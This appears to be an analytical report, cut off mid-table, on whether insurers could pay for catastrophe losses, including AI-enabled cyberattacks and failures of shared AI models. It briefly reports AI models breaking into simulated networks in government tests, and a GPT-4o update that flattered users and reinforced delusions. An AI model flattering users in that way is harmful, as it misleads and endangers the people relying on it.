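After the September 11 attacks, US property-casualty insurers took about two years to rebuild their capital. It fell from about $317 billion at the end of 2000 to $290 billion a year later, slipped again in 2002 as share prices fell, and reached about $347 billion by the end of 2003. The attacks were only part of the problem. Lynch notes that insurers had also spent years charging too little and setting aside too little for claims.

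Commercial insurance rates rose by around 20%, which did much to rebuild the industry's capital by increasing insurers' profits and attracting investors. By the end of 2001, investors had set up several new reinsurers in Bermuda, including Axis, Allied World, Endurance and Montpelier Re, each with about $1 billion or more in capital.

US insurers' capital grew from about $394 billion to $426 billion in 2005, despite Katrina and two other major hurricanes, because foreign reinsurers paid much of the loss and insurers' other business was profitable. Some reinsurers lost heavily, but within months investors again founded new ones, including Lancashire and Validus. Investors also put more money into catastrophe bonds and sidecars.

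However, some kinds of cover remained scarce after capital returned. Investors who backed hurricane reinsurance after Katrina had models of how often such storms occur, and could charge more than the losses those models predicted. After September 11, nobody had a comparable model of terrorism. New reinsurers raised billions of dollars within months, but businesses still struggled to buy terrorism insurance a year later. Insurers could similarly recover financially from an AI disaster and still refuse to cover AI.

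### Losses in an ordinary year and in a very bad one

Insurers now pay more for natural disasters in an ordinary year than they paid for Hurricane Andrew and the September 11 attacks combined, even after adjusting for inflation. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) counts 2025 as the sixth year in a row with insured losses above $100 billion. No hurricane reached the US mainland that year, yet estimates of insured losses range from Swiss Re Institute's $107 billion to Aon's $127 billion. The first half of 2026 was quieter, with $47 billion in insured losses.

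The market now "generally shrugs" at a year with $100 billion of insured losses, which might have caused trouble for some insurers a decade earlier, according to Steve Bowen, Gallagher Re's chief science officer, quoted in Artemis' *Insured catastrophe losses surpass $100bn in 2025. Market shrugs* (2025). Araullo (2026) reports in *Reinsurance market would need historic losses to budge, Gallagher Re says* that the firm thinks it would take an insured loss of at least $115 billion, more than Katrina cost, to raise catastrophe reinsurance prices much.

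Reinsurers pay a small and shrinking part of these losses. Guy Carpenter's *July 2026 Reinsurance Renewal* (2026) estimates that they bore $27 billion of the $130 billion insured loss in 2017, or 21%, but only $14 billion of $109 billion in 2025, or 13%. One reason is that reinsurers raised their attachment points sharply in 2023. Another is that thunderstorms cost insurers more than $50 billion in 2025 through many separate storms, most of them too small to reach the reinsurance layers. Losses from a series of moderate AI incidents would probably also stay with primary insurers, while those from one very large incident could reach reinsurers, as they did after September 11.

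Reinsurers' plans for 2026 assume no extreme disaster. S&P Global's *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* puts that year's catastrophe budget for the reinsurers it follows at about $21 billion, which corresponds to an insured loss of about $105 billion for the whole industry.

Insurers may have to pay much more in a very bad year than in an average one. Swiss Re Institute's long-term trend implies $148 billion of insured losses for 2026, but the institute gives a 10% chance of a peak year, in which losses could reach about $320 billion. It counts five peak years between 1995 and 2024, most recently 2017. Verisk's models, which simulate 100,000 possible years, give an average of $171 billion a year and the following extremes.

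| Chance in any one year | Worldwide insured loss of at least |
|---|---|
| 5% | $309 billion |
| 1% | $477 billion |
| 0.4% | $606 billion |

Swiss Re Institute therefore considers a loss of just over $300 billion about twice as likely as Verisk does. Both estimates cover a full year's natural disasters, which may include several large ones.

Verisk estimates the loss with a 1% chance at $433 billion in North America alone. That equals a third of US insurers' capital in mid-2026, although foreign reinsurers would pay some of it.

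## How much of the capital one event can use

US property-casualty insurers could not pay for a loss as large as their combined capital of $1.30 trillion, because each company owes only the claims on its own policies. If a disaster bankrupts one insurer, its customers cannot collect from a competitor that the disaster missed. The amount insurers can pay therefore depends on how evenly the loss is spread among them as well as on how much capital they have. By the most recent estimate, an extra $200 billion of losses in 2023 would have left about $15 billion of claims unpaid, and an extra $600 billion would have left about $170 billion unpaid. Much smaller losses would lead insurers to raise prices and turn customers away.

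### Borch's result

Suppose two insurers have $50 each to pay claims, and a disaster causes $80 of insured losses. If half the loss falls on each insurer, both pay $40 and every customer gets the full amount. If it all falls on the first insurer, that company pays $50 and fails, and its customers go without the other $30. The industry has then paid only 62.5% of the loss, even though the second insurer still has $50.

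The two companies could have prevented this by agreeing beforehand to pay half of each other's claims. The disaster would then have cost each of them $40 wherever it struck. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, Borch (1962) worked out how far such exchanges would go in an ideal market, where insurers dislike risk and can trade it at no cost. They would keep trading until each held a share of the whole industry's losses, so that what a company paid depended only on the industry's total and not on the claims from its own policies.

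*Can insurers pay for the "big one"?* (Cummins, Doherty and Lo, 2002) defines capacity as the resources the industry could deliver for a loss of a given size. It shows that, for a fixed amount of capital, capacity is greatest when every insurer's loss, after reinsurance, moves exactly in step with the industry's loss. Each insurer's share of the loss also has to be in proportion to its capital. If the first insurer in the example always bore 90% of the industry's losses, its losses would move exactly in step with the industry's, but it would owe $72 of the $80 and have only $50 to pay it.

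Real insurers are some way from this ideal, partly because reinsurance is expensive and partly because many insurers do business in only a few states. *A Re-examination of the U.S. Insurance Market's Capacity to Pay Catastrophe Losses* (Dionne and Desjardins, 2022) cites an estimate by Cummins and his co-authors that the price of reinsurance had exceeded expected claims by 65% over the previous ten years. Borch found that even without these obstacles, companies that accept the market price will not generally reach the ideal and would have to negotiate with one another to get there.

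Reinsurance also spreads a loss only if the reinsurer can pay its share, and the risk that it can't is hard to ignore when the loss is hundreds of billions of dollars. An earlier model in *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties*, of two companies that reinsure each other, leaves out reinsurer insolvency because people in the business did not usually consider it.

### The response function

Cummins and his co-authors used a response function, which estimates how much insurers would pay for an industry loss of any size. It needs only a few facts about each insurer, far less data than following a disaster through every insurance policy in the country would take.

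The first step is to estimate how much of the industry's loss would fall on a particular insurer:

m = μ + ρ × (σ / S) × (L − M)

L is the industry's loss for the year, M is its average, and S is its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies from year to year. μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the insurer's own loss. ρ is the correlation between the two losses, which is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated.

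For example, suppose an insurer loses $10 billion in an average year, with a standard deviation of $2 billion, and its losses have a correlation of 0.5 with the industry's. The industry loses $500 billion on average, with a standard deviation of $50 billion. In a year when the industry loses $700 billion, the insurer should expect to lose 10 + 0.5 × (2 / 50) × 200 = $14 billion.

It could lose more or less than that, and the standard deviation around the expected figure is:

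d = σ × √(1 − ρ²)

In the example, d is about $1.7 billion. If ρ were 1, as in Borch's ideal market, d would be zero, and the insurer could work out exactly what it owed from the industry's loss.

The insurer pays either its whole loss or everything it has, whichever is smaller. What it has, A, is its capital plus the premiums it collected to cover the year's expected claims. Averaged over all the losses it might suffer, its payment is:

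payment = A × [1 − N(c)] + m × N(c) − d × n(c), where c = (A − m) / d

If the insurer's possible losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, N(c) is the chance that it can pay in full, and n(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c. The first term covers the outcomes in which the insurer runs out of money, and the other two cover the outcomes in which it does not. The industry would pay the sum of these payments over all insurers.

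The two insurers from the earlier example each have $50, and each expects to bear $40 of the $80 loss. The table shows what happens as the split becomes less predictable.

| Standard deviation of each insurer's loss (d) | Expected payment by each insurer | Share of the $80 loss paid |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40.0 | 100% |
| $10 | $39.2 | 97.9% |
| $20 | $36.0 | 90.1% |

Every row has the same loss and the same capital. The rows differ only in how unevenly the loss is spread, which leaves a tenth of the claims unpaid in the last row.

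The function probably overstates what insurers could pay. Dionne and Desjardins point out that disasters produce extreme losses more often than a bell curve would predict. The function also assumes that an insurer's share of a catastrophe follows the same pattern as its share of ordinary losses, and that insurers keep paying until they run out of capital.

Using data up to 1997, Cummins and his co-authors found that US insurers could pay about 93% of a $100 billion loss. They projected that such a loss would make 136 companies insolvent, or 30 if they treated each insurance group as a single company. In their 1999 draft, they add that the loss would raise the price of every type of property and liability insurance.

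### What US insurers could pay

The latest version of this calculation is in *A re-examination of the US insurance market capacity* (Desjardins and Dionne, 2025). It uses the annual statements that insurers file with state regulators. The main sample has 1,445 companies with ten years of data up to 2023, which together held $1.21 trillion of capital. Losses grow steadily from year to year, and insurers can anticipate this growth and charge for it, so the paper removes the trend and measures only the variation around it.

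The paper reports that in 2023 insurers could pay 98.2% of their total losses for the year if a catastrophe accounted for $200 billion of them, 92.7% if it accounted for $400 billion and 86.5% if it accounted for $600 billion. The total includes other losses as well as the catastrophe, since the paper also gives the 98.2% figure for total losses of $860 billion, which is the $200 billion catastrophe plus $660 billion of other losses. With a $200 billion catastrophe, the unpaid amount is therefore about $15 billion, or 1.8% of $860 billion.

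| Catastrophe, $ billion | All losses that year, $ billion | Share paid | Paid, $ billion | Unpaid, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 760 | 99.8% | 758 | 2 |
| 200 | 860 | 98.2% | 845 | 15 |
| 300 | 960 | 95.8% | 920 | 40 |
| 400 | 1,060 | 92.7% | 983 | 77 |
| 500 | 1,160 | 89.6% | 1,039 | 121 |
| 600 | 1,260 | 86.5% | 1,090 | 170 |

Based on the paper's percentages, insurers pay $98 billion of the first $100 billion of catastrophe losses but only about $51 billion of the sixth $100 billion. The industry still has hundreds of billions of dollars of capital at that point, but much of it belongs to companies that owe little for the disaster. A single company holds $226 billion, more than a sixth of the total.

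The failed insurers' other customers would share the shortfall with the disaster's victims, although state guaranty funds would pay some of the claims.

The paper's figures for catastrophes above $600 billion, where its table stops, are inconsistent. Its text gives 78.8% as the share of total losses paid after a $700 billion catastrophe, but also for total losses of $1,460 billion, which implies an $800 billion catastrophe. Elsewhere it gives 74.4% for $800 billion. The table's percentages fall by about three points for each additional $100 billion, so 78.8% fits $800 billion better. About $310 billion would then go unpaid, but none of the figures in this range is very reliable.

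Insurers' capacity has grown a good deal since 1997, when they could pay only 81.3% of losses after a $200 billion catastrophe. Prices have nearly doubled since then, so the fairer comparison is with a $400 billion catastrophe in 2023, when they could pay 92.7%. The improvement since 2020 is less clear. For a $200 billion catastrophe, the share paid rose from 97.7% to 98.2%, but ordinary losses had also grown by some $200 billion, and the unpaid amount was about $15 billion in both years. The shortfall shrank only for larger catastrophes, falling from $243 billion to $170 billion for a $600 billion catastrophe.

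The results also depend somewhat on the choice of data. With another set of figures from the same statements, the share paid at $600 billion falls to 82.8%, which leaves $217 billion unpaid. If insurance groups always rescued their subsidiaries, the share would rise to 88.7%. The paper's total for the industry's capital, $1.23 trillion in 2023, is higher than the $1.13 trillion that Verisk counted in mid-2025. The paper's total probably comes from adding up companies' separate accounts and so includes some capital twice, which would make insurers look stronger than they are.

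### What the estimate leaves out

Desjardins and Dionne measure losses after reinsurance, so their figures cover the part of a catastrophe that stays with companies filing accounts in the United States. Foreign reinsurers would pay an additional part. If they paid a fifth of a $500 billion insured loss, those companies would face $400 billion, and the unpaid amount would fall from $121 billion to $77 billion.

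The estimate also uses insurers' capital at the end of 2023. A disaster that pushed down share and bond prices would leave them with less capital.

Liability claims are different because courts can take years to decide who owes what. The delay lets insurers use several years of profits to pay, but it also means that they may not know how much they owe. An insurer that sets aside $2 billion for lawsuits and eventually owes $6 billion may in the meantime have paid dividends and sold new policies with capital it did not really have. Insurers fail this way more often than they fail because of storms. Dionne and Desjardins cite an AM Best database of more than 1,000 US insurers that have failed since 1969, in which natural disasters account for only 7% of the failures. The most common causes were inadequate reserves, low prices and rapid growth.

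### Why insurers stop selling before they run out of money

Regulators aim to step in while an insurer can still pay its customers, so they do not let it spend its capital down to zero. American regulators calculate a minimum for each company, called risk-based capital, from the risks it has taken on. They decide when to step in by comparing the company's capital with a figure called the authorized control level. A company whose capital falls below twice that level has to give its regulator a plan for restoring its capital. The regulator may take over the company if its capital falls below the level itself, and must do so if it falls below 70% of the level.

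The hypothetical insurer in the first section had $1,000 million of capital. Suppose its authorized control level is $250 million and it needs $750 million to keep its credit rating.

| Loss, $ million | Capital left, $ million | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 750 | Any further loss costs the insurer its rating |
| 500 | 500 | Any further loss obliges it to file a recovery plan |
| 750 | 250 | Any further loss allows the regulator to take over |
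| 825 | 175 | Any further loss obliges the regulator to take over |
| 1,000 | 0 | The insurer can no longer pay all its claims |

In the earlier example, a hurricane that destroyed two resorts cost this insurer $800 million. The insurer could still pay every claim, but its regulator would already have been allowed to take control of it.

The rating usually matters first. Many businesses and lenders accept only highly rated insurers, so an insurer that is downgraded can lose its best customers within months. Managers therefore have good reason to treat the $750 million as their minimum, which leaves only a quarter of the capital for a disaster if they want to keep doing business as before.

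Capital also has to support next year's policies. To keep the same margin of safety, an insurer that has lost 30% of its capital must either sell about 30% less insurance or raise new capital. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, insurers usually respond by cutting back wherever exposure exceeds capacity and passing risk to others. After Hurricane Andrew, the reinsurers that might have accepted that risk were also cutting back. *Property Cat Woes Have Financial Solutions* (Chichilnisky, 1997) reports that 46 reinsurers left the business or stopped selling catastrophe cover within a year.

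Investors do not always replace lost capital quickly. Froot and O'Connell cite 1990s research finding that insurers raise little money by issuing securities after their net worth falls. But investors founded new reinsurers after September 11 and Katrina, which shows that they can supply capital faster, at least for risks they think they can price.

### The loss at which the market reacts

Brokers and rating agencies have estimated how large an insured loss would have to be before reinsurers reacted. The lowest estimate, which Araullo reports from Gallagher Re, is $115 billion, or about 9% of US insurers' capital.

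AM Best's Dan Hofmeister gave a figure closer to $150 billion in *With US$100bn losses now the norm, rising attachment points create new dynamic* (Alcock, 2025). A $100 billion loss would have hurt reinsurers more three years earlier, before many of them raised their attachment points by 50 to 100%. Hofmeister added that the size of each event matters as well as the total, since ten $10 billion disasters might cost reinsurers nothing while a single $100 billion disaster could reduce their capital.

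S&P Global expects the 20 large reinsurers it follows to withstand an industry loss of more than $300 billion and still meet its strictest capital standard, a 99.99% confidence level. Its chief analytical officer, Simon Ashworth, compared such a loss to three Hurricane Katrinas in one year and said reinsurers would keep their credit ratings, according to The Royal Gazette's *Reinsurers are pulling back as catastrophe worsens, says S&P Global* (2025).

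The 20 reinsurers would bear only about $60 billion of a $300 billion industry loss, based on S&P Global's long-term estimate that they take about 20% of the industry's catastrophe losses. The reinsurers expect to earn about $51 billion before tax in 2026, after allowing about $21 billion for catastrophes. Together these amounts come to $72 billion, so in a year with no other large losses they could pay their share without drawing on their capital. The remaining $240 billion would fall on primary insurers, other reinsurers and investors.

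Reinsurers look this strong partly because they now leave more of the losses to primary insurers.

### If AI caused the loss

All these estimates are based on experience with storms, earthquakes and ordinary claims, so we can only infer how far they would apply to an AI disaster.

A hurricane falls hardest on insurers with many policies on one stretch of coast, while the failure of a widely used AI model would affect businesses all over the country and therefore many more insurers. In the response function, ρ would be higher and d lower, so insurers could pay a larger share of the loss than they could for a hurricane of the same size. But each insurer's part of the loss would depend on which of its policies cover AI incidents, not on how much capital it holds. Companies that mainly insure homes and cars hold a large part of the industry's capital, and might owe very little after a cyberattack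 on businesses.

The wider spread also makes a very large loss more likely. Borch's condition concerns the best way to share a loss of a given size, and sharing does not create more capital. If an AI disaster hit the customers of both insurers in the first example, and each insurer owed $80, they would share the loss equally but have only $100 between them to pay $160 of claims.

Insurers rely on their different lines of business not having very large losses at the same time. A company with three lines, each of which could lose $300 million in a terrible year, might therefore reasonably hold $500 million for all three. An AI system that caused physical damage, business interruption and lawsuits could produce losses in all three lines at once and cost the company $900 million. Hartwig's *September 11, 2001*, written about a year after the attacks, describes a similar event. It notes that besides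 catastrophic property losses, the attacks caused the first catastrophic losses in life, disability and workers' compensation insurance.

Similarly, reinsurers can promise money to insurers in Florida, Japan and Germany because the three are very unlikely to have their worst disasters in the same year. An attack on software used in all three would bring claims from all of them at once.

Reinsurers would probably also bear a larger share of an AI loss than of a hurricane loss. In *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026), S&P Global Ratings expects them to remain the main absorbers of accumulated cyber risk, and cyber insurers already pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers. If the 20 large reinsurers bore half of a cyber loss, an industry loss of $120 billion would cost them $60 billion. That is as much as they would lose in a year with $300 billion of natural disaster losses if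 they bore a fifth of the total. This is a rough guide, since other reinsurers would take some of the half and many contracts cap what the reinsurer pays. On the other hand, the 20 reinsurers pass on about half of their own exposure to extreme natural catastrophes, and much of that protection would not cover a cyberattack.

The market might also react sooner to an AI loss than to a storm of the same size, because insurers know roughly how often to expect large storms but would have no such estimate for AI disasters. David Flandro of the broker Guy Carpenter told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that a $50 billion terrorist attack could affect the market more than a $50 billion hurricane, because of the surprise. After a first very large AI disaster, insurers might withdraw cover, as they did for terrorism.

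## Loss estimates for AI-enabled cyberattacks and failures of shared AI systems

Catastrophe models suggest that a once-in-200-years cyber loss would cost insurers up to $46 billion worldwide, somewhat less than Hurricane Ian did. The cost to the economy could be far larger. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance marketplace, estimates that a successful attack on a major payments system would cost the world $3.5 trillion of output over five years. Both estimates predate the AI models that can now break into company networks unaided. There appears to be no public estimate of insurers' losses if an AI model used by thousands of businesses failed for weeks.

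### Attacks on widely used software

An attack of this kind starts with a flaw that the software's makers have missed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It worked with more than 50 companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, to strengthen their defences first, as Weiss recounts in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*

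The attacker then has to write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) and run it against many companies before they install a fix. AI speeds up this step too. A company's losses usually come after the break-in, when the attacker encrypts its files and demands a ransom, or steals its customers' data.

Lost income makes up most of the insured cost when systems stop working. The broker Guy Carpenter and the modelling firm CyberCube simulated 23 cyber catastrophes in a study that Insurance Journal (2019) summarised. Business interruption made up 94.4% of the insured cost when customers of a leading operating system lost their data, and 92% when a major cloud provider had a long outage. Customers' lawsuits account for more of the cost of data theft, because the victim's business keeps running.

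In October 2026 insurers thought they might be seeing the start of such a catastrophe. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, had two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers released patches on October 21, and *Millions of Hacking Attempts as Companies, Governments Rush to Patch PHP Flaws* (Baptista, Sterling and Katsumura, 2026) describes the rush to install them. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) reports that manufacturers had also built PHP into products whose owners could not patch it and might not know it was there. According to *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026), the rating agency AM Best said this kind of risk had long made cyber insurers cautious about growing.

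Two weeks later, attackers had made millions of attempts, but insurers had received few claims. In *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*, Hinton (2026) reports the reasons given by Tiago Henriques of the cyber insurer Coalition. An attacker can crash a vulnerable server in an afternoon but can need months to take control of it, because most servers shuffle the locations of programs in memory and the attacker has to work out where to send instructions. An exploit that works on one version of PHP also fails on the next, and the vulnerable servers run dozens of versions.

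Henriques expected claims to follow the break-ins by some weeks. AM Best thought that attackers might wait even longer and that lawsuits would spread the losses over a longer period. CyberCube did not expect a single catastrophe. The flaws did not cause a mass loss in their first weeks, but they may still produce many separate claims.

The delay that protected insurers may not last. Hinton also cites OffSec, a security training company, which says researchers used AI to complete exploit work in a week that had once taken a top team months. If attackers could adapt an exploit to each version that quickly, the variety of PHP servers would offer much less protection. Companies are also slow to repair their systems. According to Leroy Terrelonge of Moody's Ratings, the median rated company took 87 days to fix half of its known exploited flaws.

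### The evidence of late 2026

AI models became much better at breaking into networks during 2026. In April, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a weakly defended simulated company network in three of ten attempts, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute, quoted by Weiss, was unsure whether the model could attack a well-defended network. In December the institute reported that two newer models, both from OpenAI, had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, although nobody was actively defending that network and a setup error had given the models extra access.

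Insurers argued in the spring that such models were expensive to run, which limited how widely attackers could use them. Alessandro Lezzi of the insurer Beazley made this point to Snape in *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?*, but added that it could change. The newer OpenAI model also weakens this argument, because it typically completed the institute's hardest test for less than $200.

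Actual attacks have also increased. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap AI models. It described the attacks as faster and cheaper versions of familiar ones, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

The claims data available so far show no sudden jump in losses from software flaws. Such flaws caused 7.0% of one cyber insurer's losses this year, down from 25% in late 2024, according to Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026). But that figure comes from a single insurer and predates the increase the NCSC reported.

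AI also helps defenders. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla used Mythos to ship 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. In June, Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer Everest, called cyber risk "the same arms race we were before AI" (Insurance Journal, *Mythos Myths*, 2026). The later test results make it harder to accept that nothing has changed, but they show what attackers could do, and insurers' losses also depend on how quickly companies fix their software.

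### Failures of shared AI systems

Businesses can also suffer losses without being attacked themselves. Thousands now send work to a few AI models that run on computers belonging to the models' developers or to cloud companies. A developer may have an outage or release a faulty update, or an intruder may tamper with a model.

A government can also order a model withdrawn. Anthropic's Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced it offline, and it returned on July 1, according to *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum. A customer that had rebuilt its operations around the model in those three days would have faced the same disruption as in a technical failure.

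The failure would spread faster than the PHP attacks did because customers use the same hosted model, without differences between versions that could protect some of them. The developer can also fix it faster, since one correction reaches every customer, whereas each website owner had to install the PHP fix separately. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers would keep working through an outage at the developer, but any hidden flaw in the model would also be in the company's systems.

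When a shared AI model fails, the costs depend on whether it stops or keeps giving wrong answers. If it stops, customers mostly lose income, and they have little to restore because their own systems are intact. If it gives wrong answers, they may not notice for weeks. A corrupted model might make errors in drug doses, loan approvals and tax returns. Customers would have to find and correct every affected decision, and people harmed by the errors would sue. Liability would then probably cost more than business interruption, and the claims would fall on several kinds of policy besides cyber insurance.

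One decision can change a model for everyone who uses it. In a small case in 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, and many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later.

The cost of an outage is limited because a computer system can often resume work as soon as someone restores it, whereas a destroyed factory takes months to rebuild. *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, a Casualty Actuarial Society article, cites the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's view that this quick recovery puts a lower ceiling on cyber losses than on losses from other catastrophes. The ceiling would be higher if a model had given bad advice, since repairing the model would not undo what customers had already done with the advice.

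### The Lloyd's payments scenario

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modeled a hypothetical cyberattack on a major financial payments system that disrupted businesses around the world. They estimated its cost as GDP at risk, which is the total output lost over five years compared with a forecast without the attack. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical country.

| Year | Output without the attack, $ billion | Output after the attack, $ billion | Shortfall, $ billion |
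|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,020 | 1,010 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,040 | 1,035 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,061 | 1,061 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,082 | 1,082 | 0 |
| Total | 5,203 | 5,168 | 35 |

The five-year loss is $35 billion, or 0.7% of what the country would otherwise have produced. More than half of it falls in the first year, but the country is still poorer in the third year than it would have been. The loss in the Lloyd's scenario is proportionally similar, at about 0.6% of world output over five years. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

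Lloyd's explains that the model adds up losses from individual countries to reach the world total, including losses that spread from one country to another. If American companies cannot pay their suppliers in Japan, the suppliers' lost output counts too. Stolen money would not count, because theft moves wealth without directly reducing output.

The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by their probabilities.

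| Version | Output lost over five years | Stated probability | Stated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | Once in 30 years |
| Severe | About $9 trillion | 0.50% | Once in 200 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | Once in 1,000 years |
| Weighted average | $3.5 trillion | 3.94% in total | |

Lloyd's announcement gives no loss for the middle version, but the average implies that it is about $9 trillion. Multiplying the $3.5 trillion by the total probability gives an expected loss of about $140 billion, the figure Lloyd's published.

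It is unclear whether the probabilities cover one year or five. Lloyd's calls them the chances of an attack in the next five years, but an event that happens once in 30 years has a 3.3% chance of happening in any one year. Its glossary also gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss, which suggests yearly odds. The chance of some version of the attack within five years is about 18% if the odds are yearly and about 4% if they cover the full five years.

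The scenario dates from October 2023, before AI models could carry out a complex attack on their own. AI could make such an attack more likely, or let attackers disable several systems at once. It would not necessarily make the attack more expensive, because a week without payments costs businesses the same whoever caused it. Andrew Bailey, chair of the international Financial Stability Board, told finance ministers in August 2026 that frontier AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate threat to the financial system. Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the system's dependence on a few cloud and technology providers.

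Trout and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They suggest that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years if businesses stopped adopting AI and insurers withdrew cover. They draw on the same kind of cyber scenarios as Lloyd's, so their estimate isn't independent support for the Lloyd's figure.

### Insured losses in cyber catastrophe models

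A cyber catastrophe model estimates only what insurers would pay. It contains a catalogue of possible events, each with an attacker or accident, a method, a shared technology and a set of consequences. For each event, the model estimates which insured companies use the technology, how long they would be unable to operate, and how much their policies would pay after deductibles and limits. It then simulates many thousands of years. If insured losses exceed $40 billion in 0.5% of the simulated years, $40 billion is the 1-in-200-year loss.

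Guy Carpenter compared three cyber loss models in 2023. Their estimates ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for a 1-in-200-year loss, and from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion, a more than fourfold difference, for a 1-in-50-year loss (Carrier Management, 2023). A year later, the highest 1-in-200-year estimate had risen by 38% to $46 billion, according to Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn*. This appears to be the latest public global estimate of its kind.

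Guy Carpenter (2025) and the modelling firm Cyence estimated US cyber insurers' losses in a very bad year, one with a 1% chance of happening. For every $100 of premiums, insurers would owe $105 for one catastrophe and $69 for ordinary claims. The catastrophe would cost them $9.9 billion, or 2.5 to 3 times NotPetya's insured loss in 2025 prices. Guy Carpenter thought such a year could make cyber insurance much more expensive.

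*The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake* (Sellers) reports a higher figure from Ian Newman of the broker Gallagher Re. At a 2025 conference, Newman defined a cyber "peak peril", a risk on the scale of a major hurricane, as an event that would cost reinsurers $30 billion to $50 billion. He gave no probability for such an event. If reinsurers paid half of the loss, the total insured loss would be $60 billion to $100 billion, well above the 1-in-200-year estimates.

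| Estimate | What it measures | Chance in a year | Loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier Management, 2023 | World insured loss | 2% | 5.5 to 24.4 |
| Carrier Management, 2023 | World insured loss | 0.5% | 15.6 to 33.4 |
| Insurance Insider, 2024 | World insured loss | 0.5% | Up to 46 |
| Guy Carpenter, 2025 | US insured loss from one event | 1% | 9.9 |
| Sellers, 2025 | Reinsurers' loss from one event | Not given | 30 to 50 |

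Even a $46 billion loss is only about 4% of US property-casualty insurers' capital, and less than half of the $115 billion that Gallagher Re thinks it would take to move catastrophe reinsurance prices much. It is, however, equal to three years of worldwide cyber premiums. Insurers as a whole could pay for every loss in the table, but some of those that specialise in cyber risk might not be able to.

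These figures are far smaller than $3.5 trillion mainly because most of the lost output in the Lloyd's scenario would come from businesses with little or no cyber insurance. The models may also miss some losses. Moody's notes that they do not fully account for events that cause very large losses at a few companies with something in common, such as a specialist supplier.

### How modellers have adjusted for AI

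Modellers have mostly treated AI as making existing attacks more frequent and severe. Guy Carpenter (2024) worked with CyberCube to link advances in AI to particular parts of CyberCube's catastrophe model, and warned that models based on past events might no longer be adequate. Two specialists at Marsh Re, as Guy Carpenter is now called, take much the same view in *Cyber risk in the age of AI* (Cordonnier and Davis, 2026). They see no entirely new classes of attack, but think AI makes it more likely that a fast-moving event will hit widely used software or a shared service.

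After Anthropic announced Mythos, CyberCube published *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), which gives model estimates of how far insurers' results could differ from their plans in a single year. The figures use the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. The last column converts them to dollars, assuming worldwide cyber premiums of $15 billion.

| Rise in the loss ratio above plan | Chance in a year | Extra claims worldwide, $ billion |
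|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% | 1.5 |
| 20 points | 10% | 3.0 |
| 30 points | Low single digits | 4.5 |

The largest of these has a precedent in 2019, when rented ransomware spread quickly among criminals and the average US loss ratio rose by 30 percentage points. Insurers did not fully recognise the change until they saw their annual results early in 2020. Weiss puts annual insured losses from ransomware at $500 million in 2019 and $4 billion to $6 billion in 2025. The market survived by raising prices and requiring better security, but only after insurers had lost money.

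CyberCube's percentages describe settings its model already had when Mythos appeared, so they don't measure Mythos's effect. The model also has a "High" frequency mode for periods when attacks become easier or attackers become less cautious. CyberCube suggested that both might now be true, but did not publish this mode's loss estimates.

If AI made every catastrophe in a model twice as likely but no worse, a loss that used to occur once in 400 years would occur once in 200. As a rough estimate, if losses grew with rarity at the rate implied by the 2023 estimates, the $46 billion figure would rise to between $54 billion and $77 billion, a wide range because the models disagreed. Insurers could still afford that. To threaten the industry's capital, AI would have to make individual events many times larger, for example by letting one attack succeed against far more companies.

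Some insurers are preparing for larger events. Snape reports that Beazley has bought more than $1 billion of protection against systemic cyber losses. The BIS, an institution owned by central banks, says it is still unclear whether the latest AI models will make companies safer or less safe overall.

### Whether AI is a new single point of failure

A single point of failure is a shared technology, such as a large cloud provider, whose breakdown would stop many companies at once. In spring 2025, Guy Carpenter's specialists argued that AI was not one. Rich McCauley said too few companies used it and too little of their revenue depended on it. CyberCube and Cyence agreed, although the two firms often have quite different views, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. Matthew Berninger of Marsh McLennan, Guy Carpenter's parent company, added that AI could still have a similar effect by helping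 an attacker go from ten attacks a week to a hundred.

Trout and colleagues treat the main frontier AI developers as single points of failure. They argue that because so few developers supply most of the market, a defect in one model could affect thousands of policyholders. They also report that companies' spending on frontier AI more than tripled in 2025, and that developers have yet to match the big cloud companies' record of reliability.

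CyberCube seems to have changed its position. It now sorts AI losses into six families of events in the 2026 report by Laux and colleagues, and the sixth covers AI as a single point of failure.

| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
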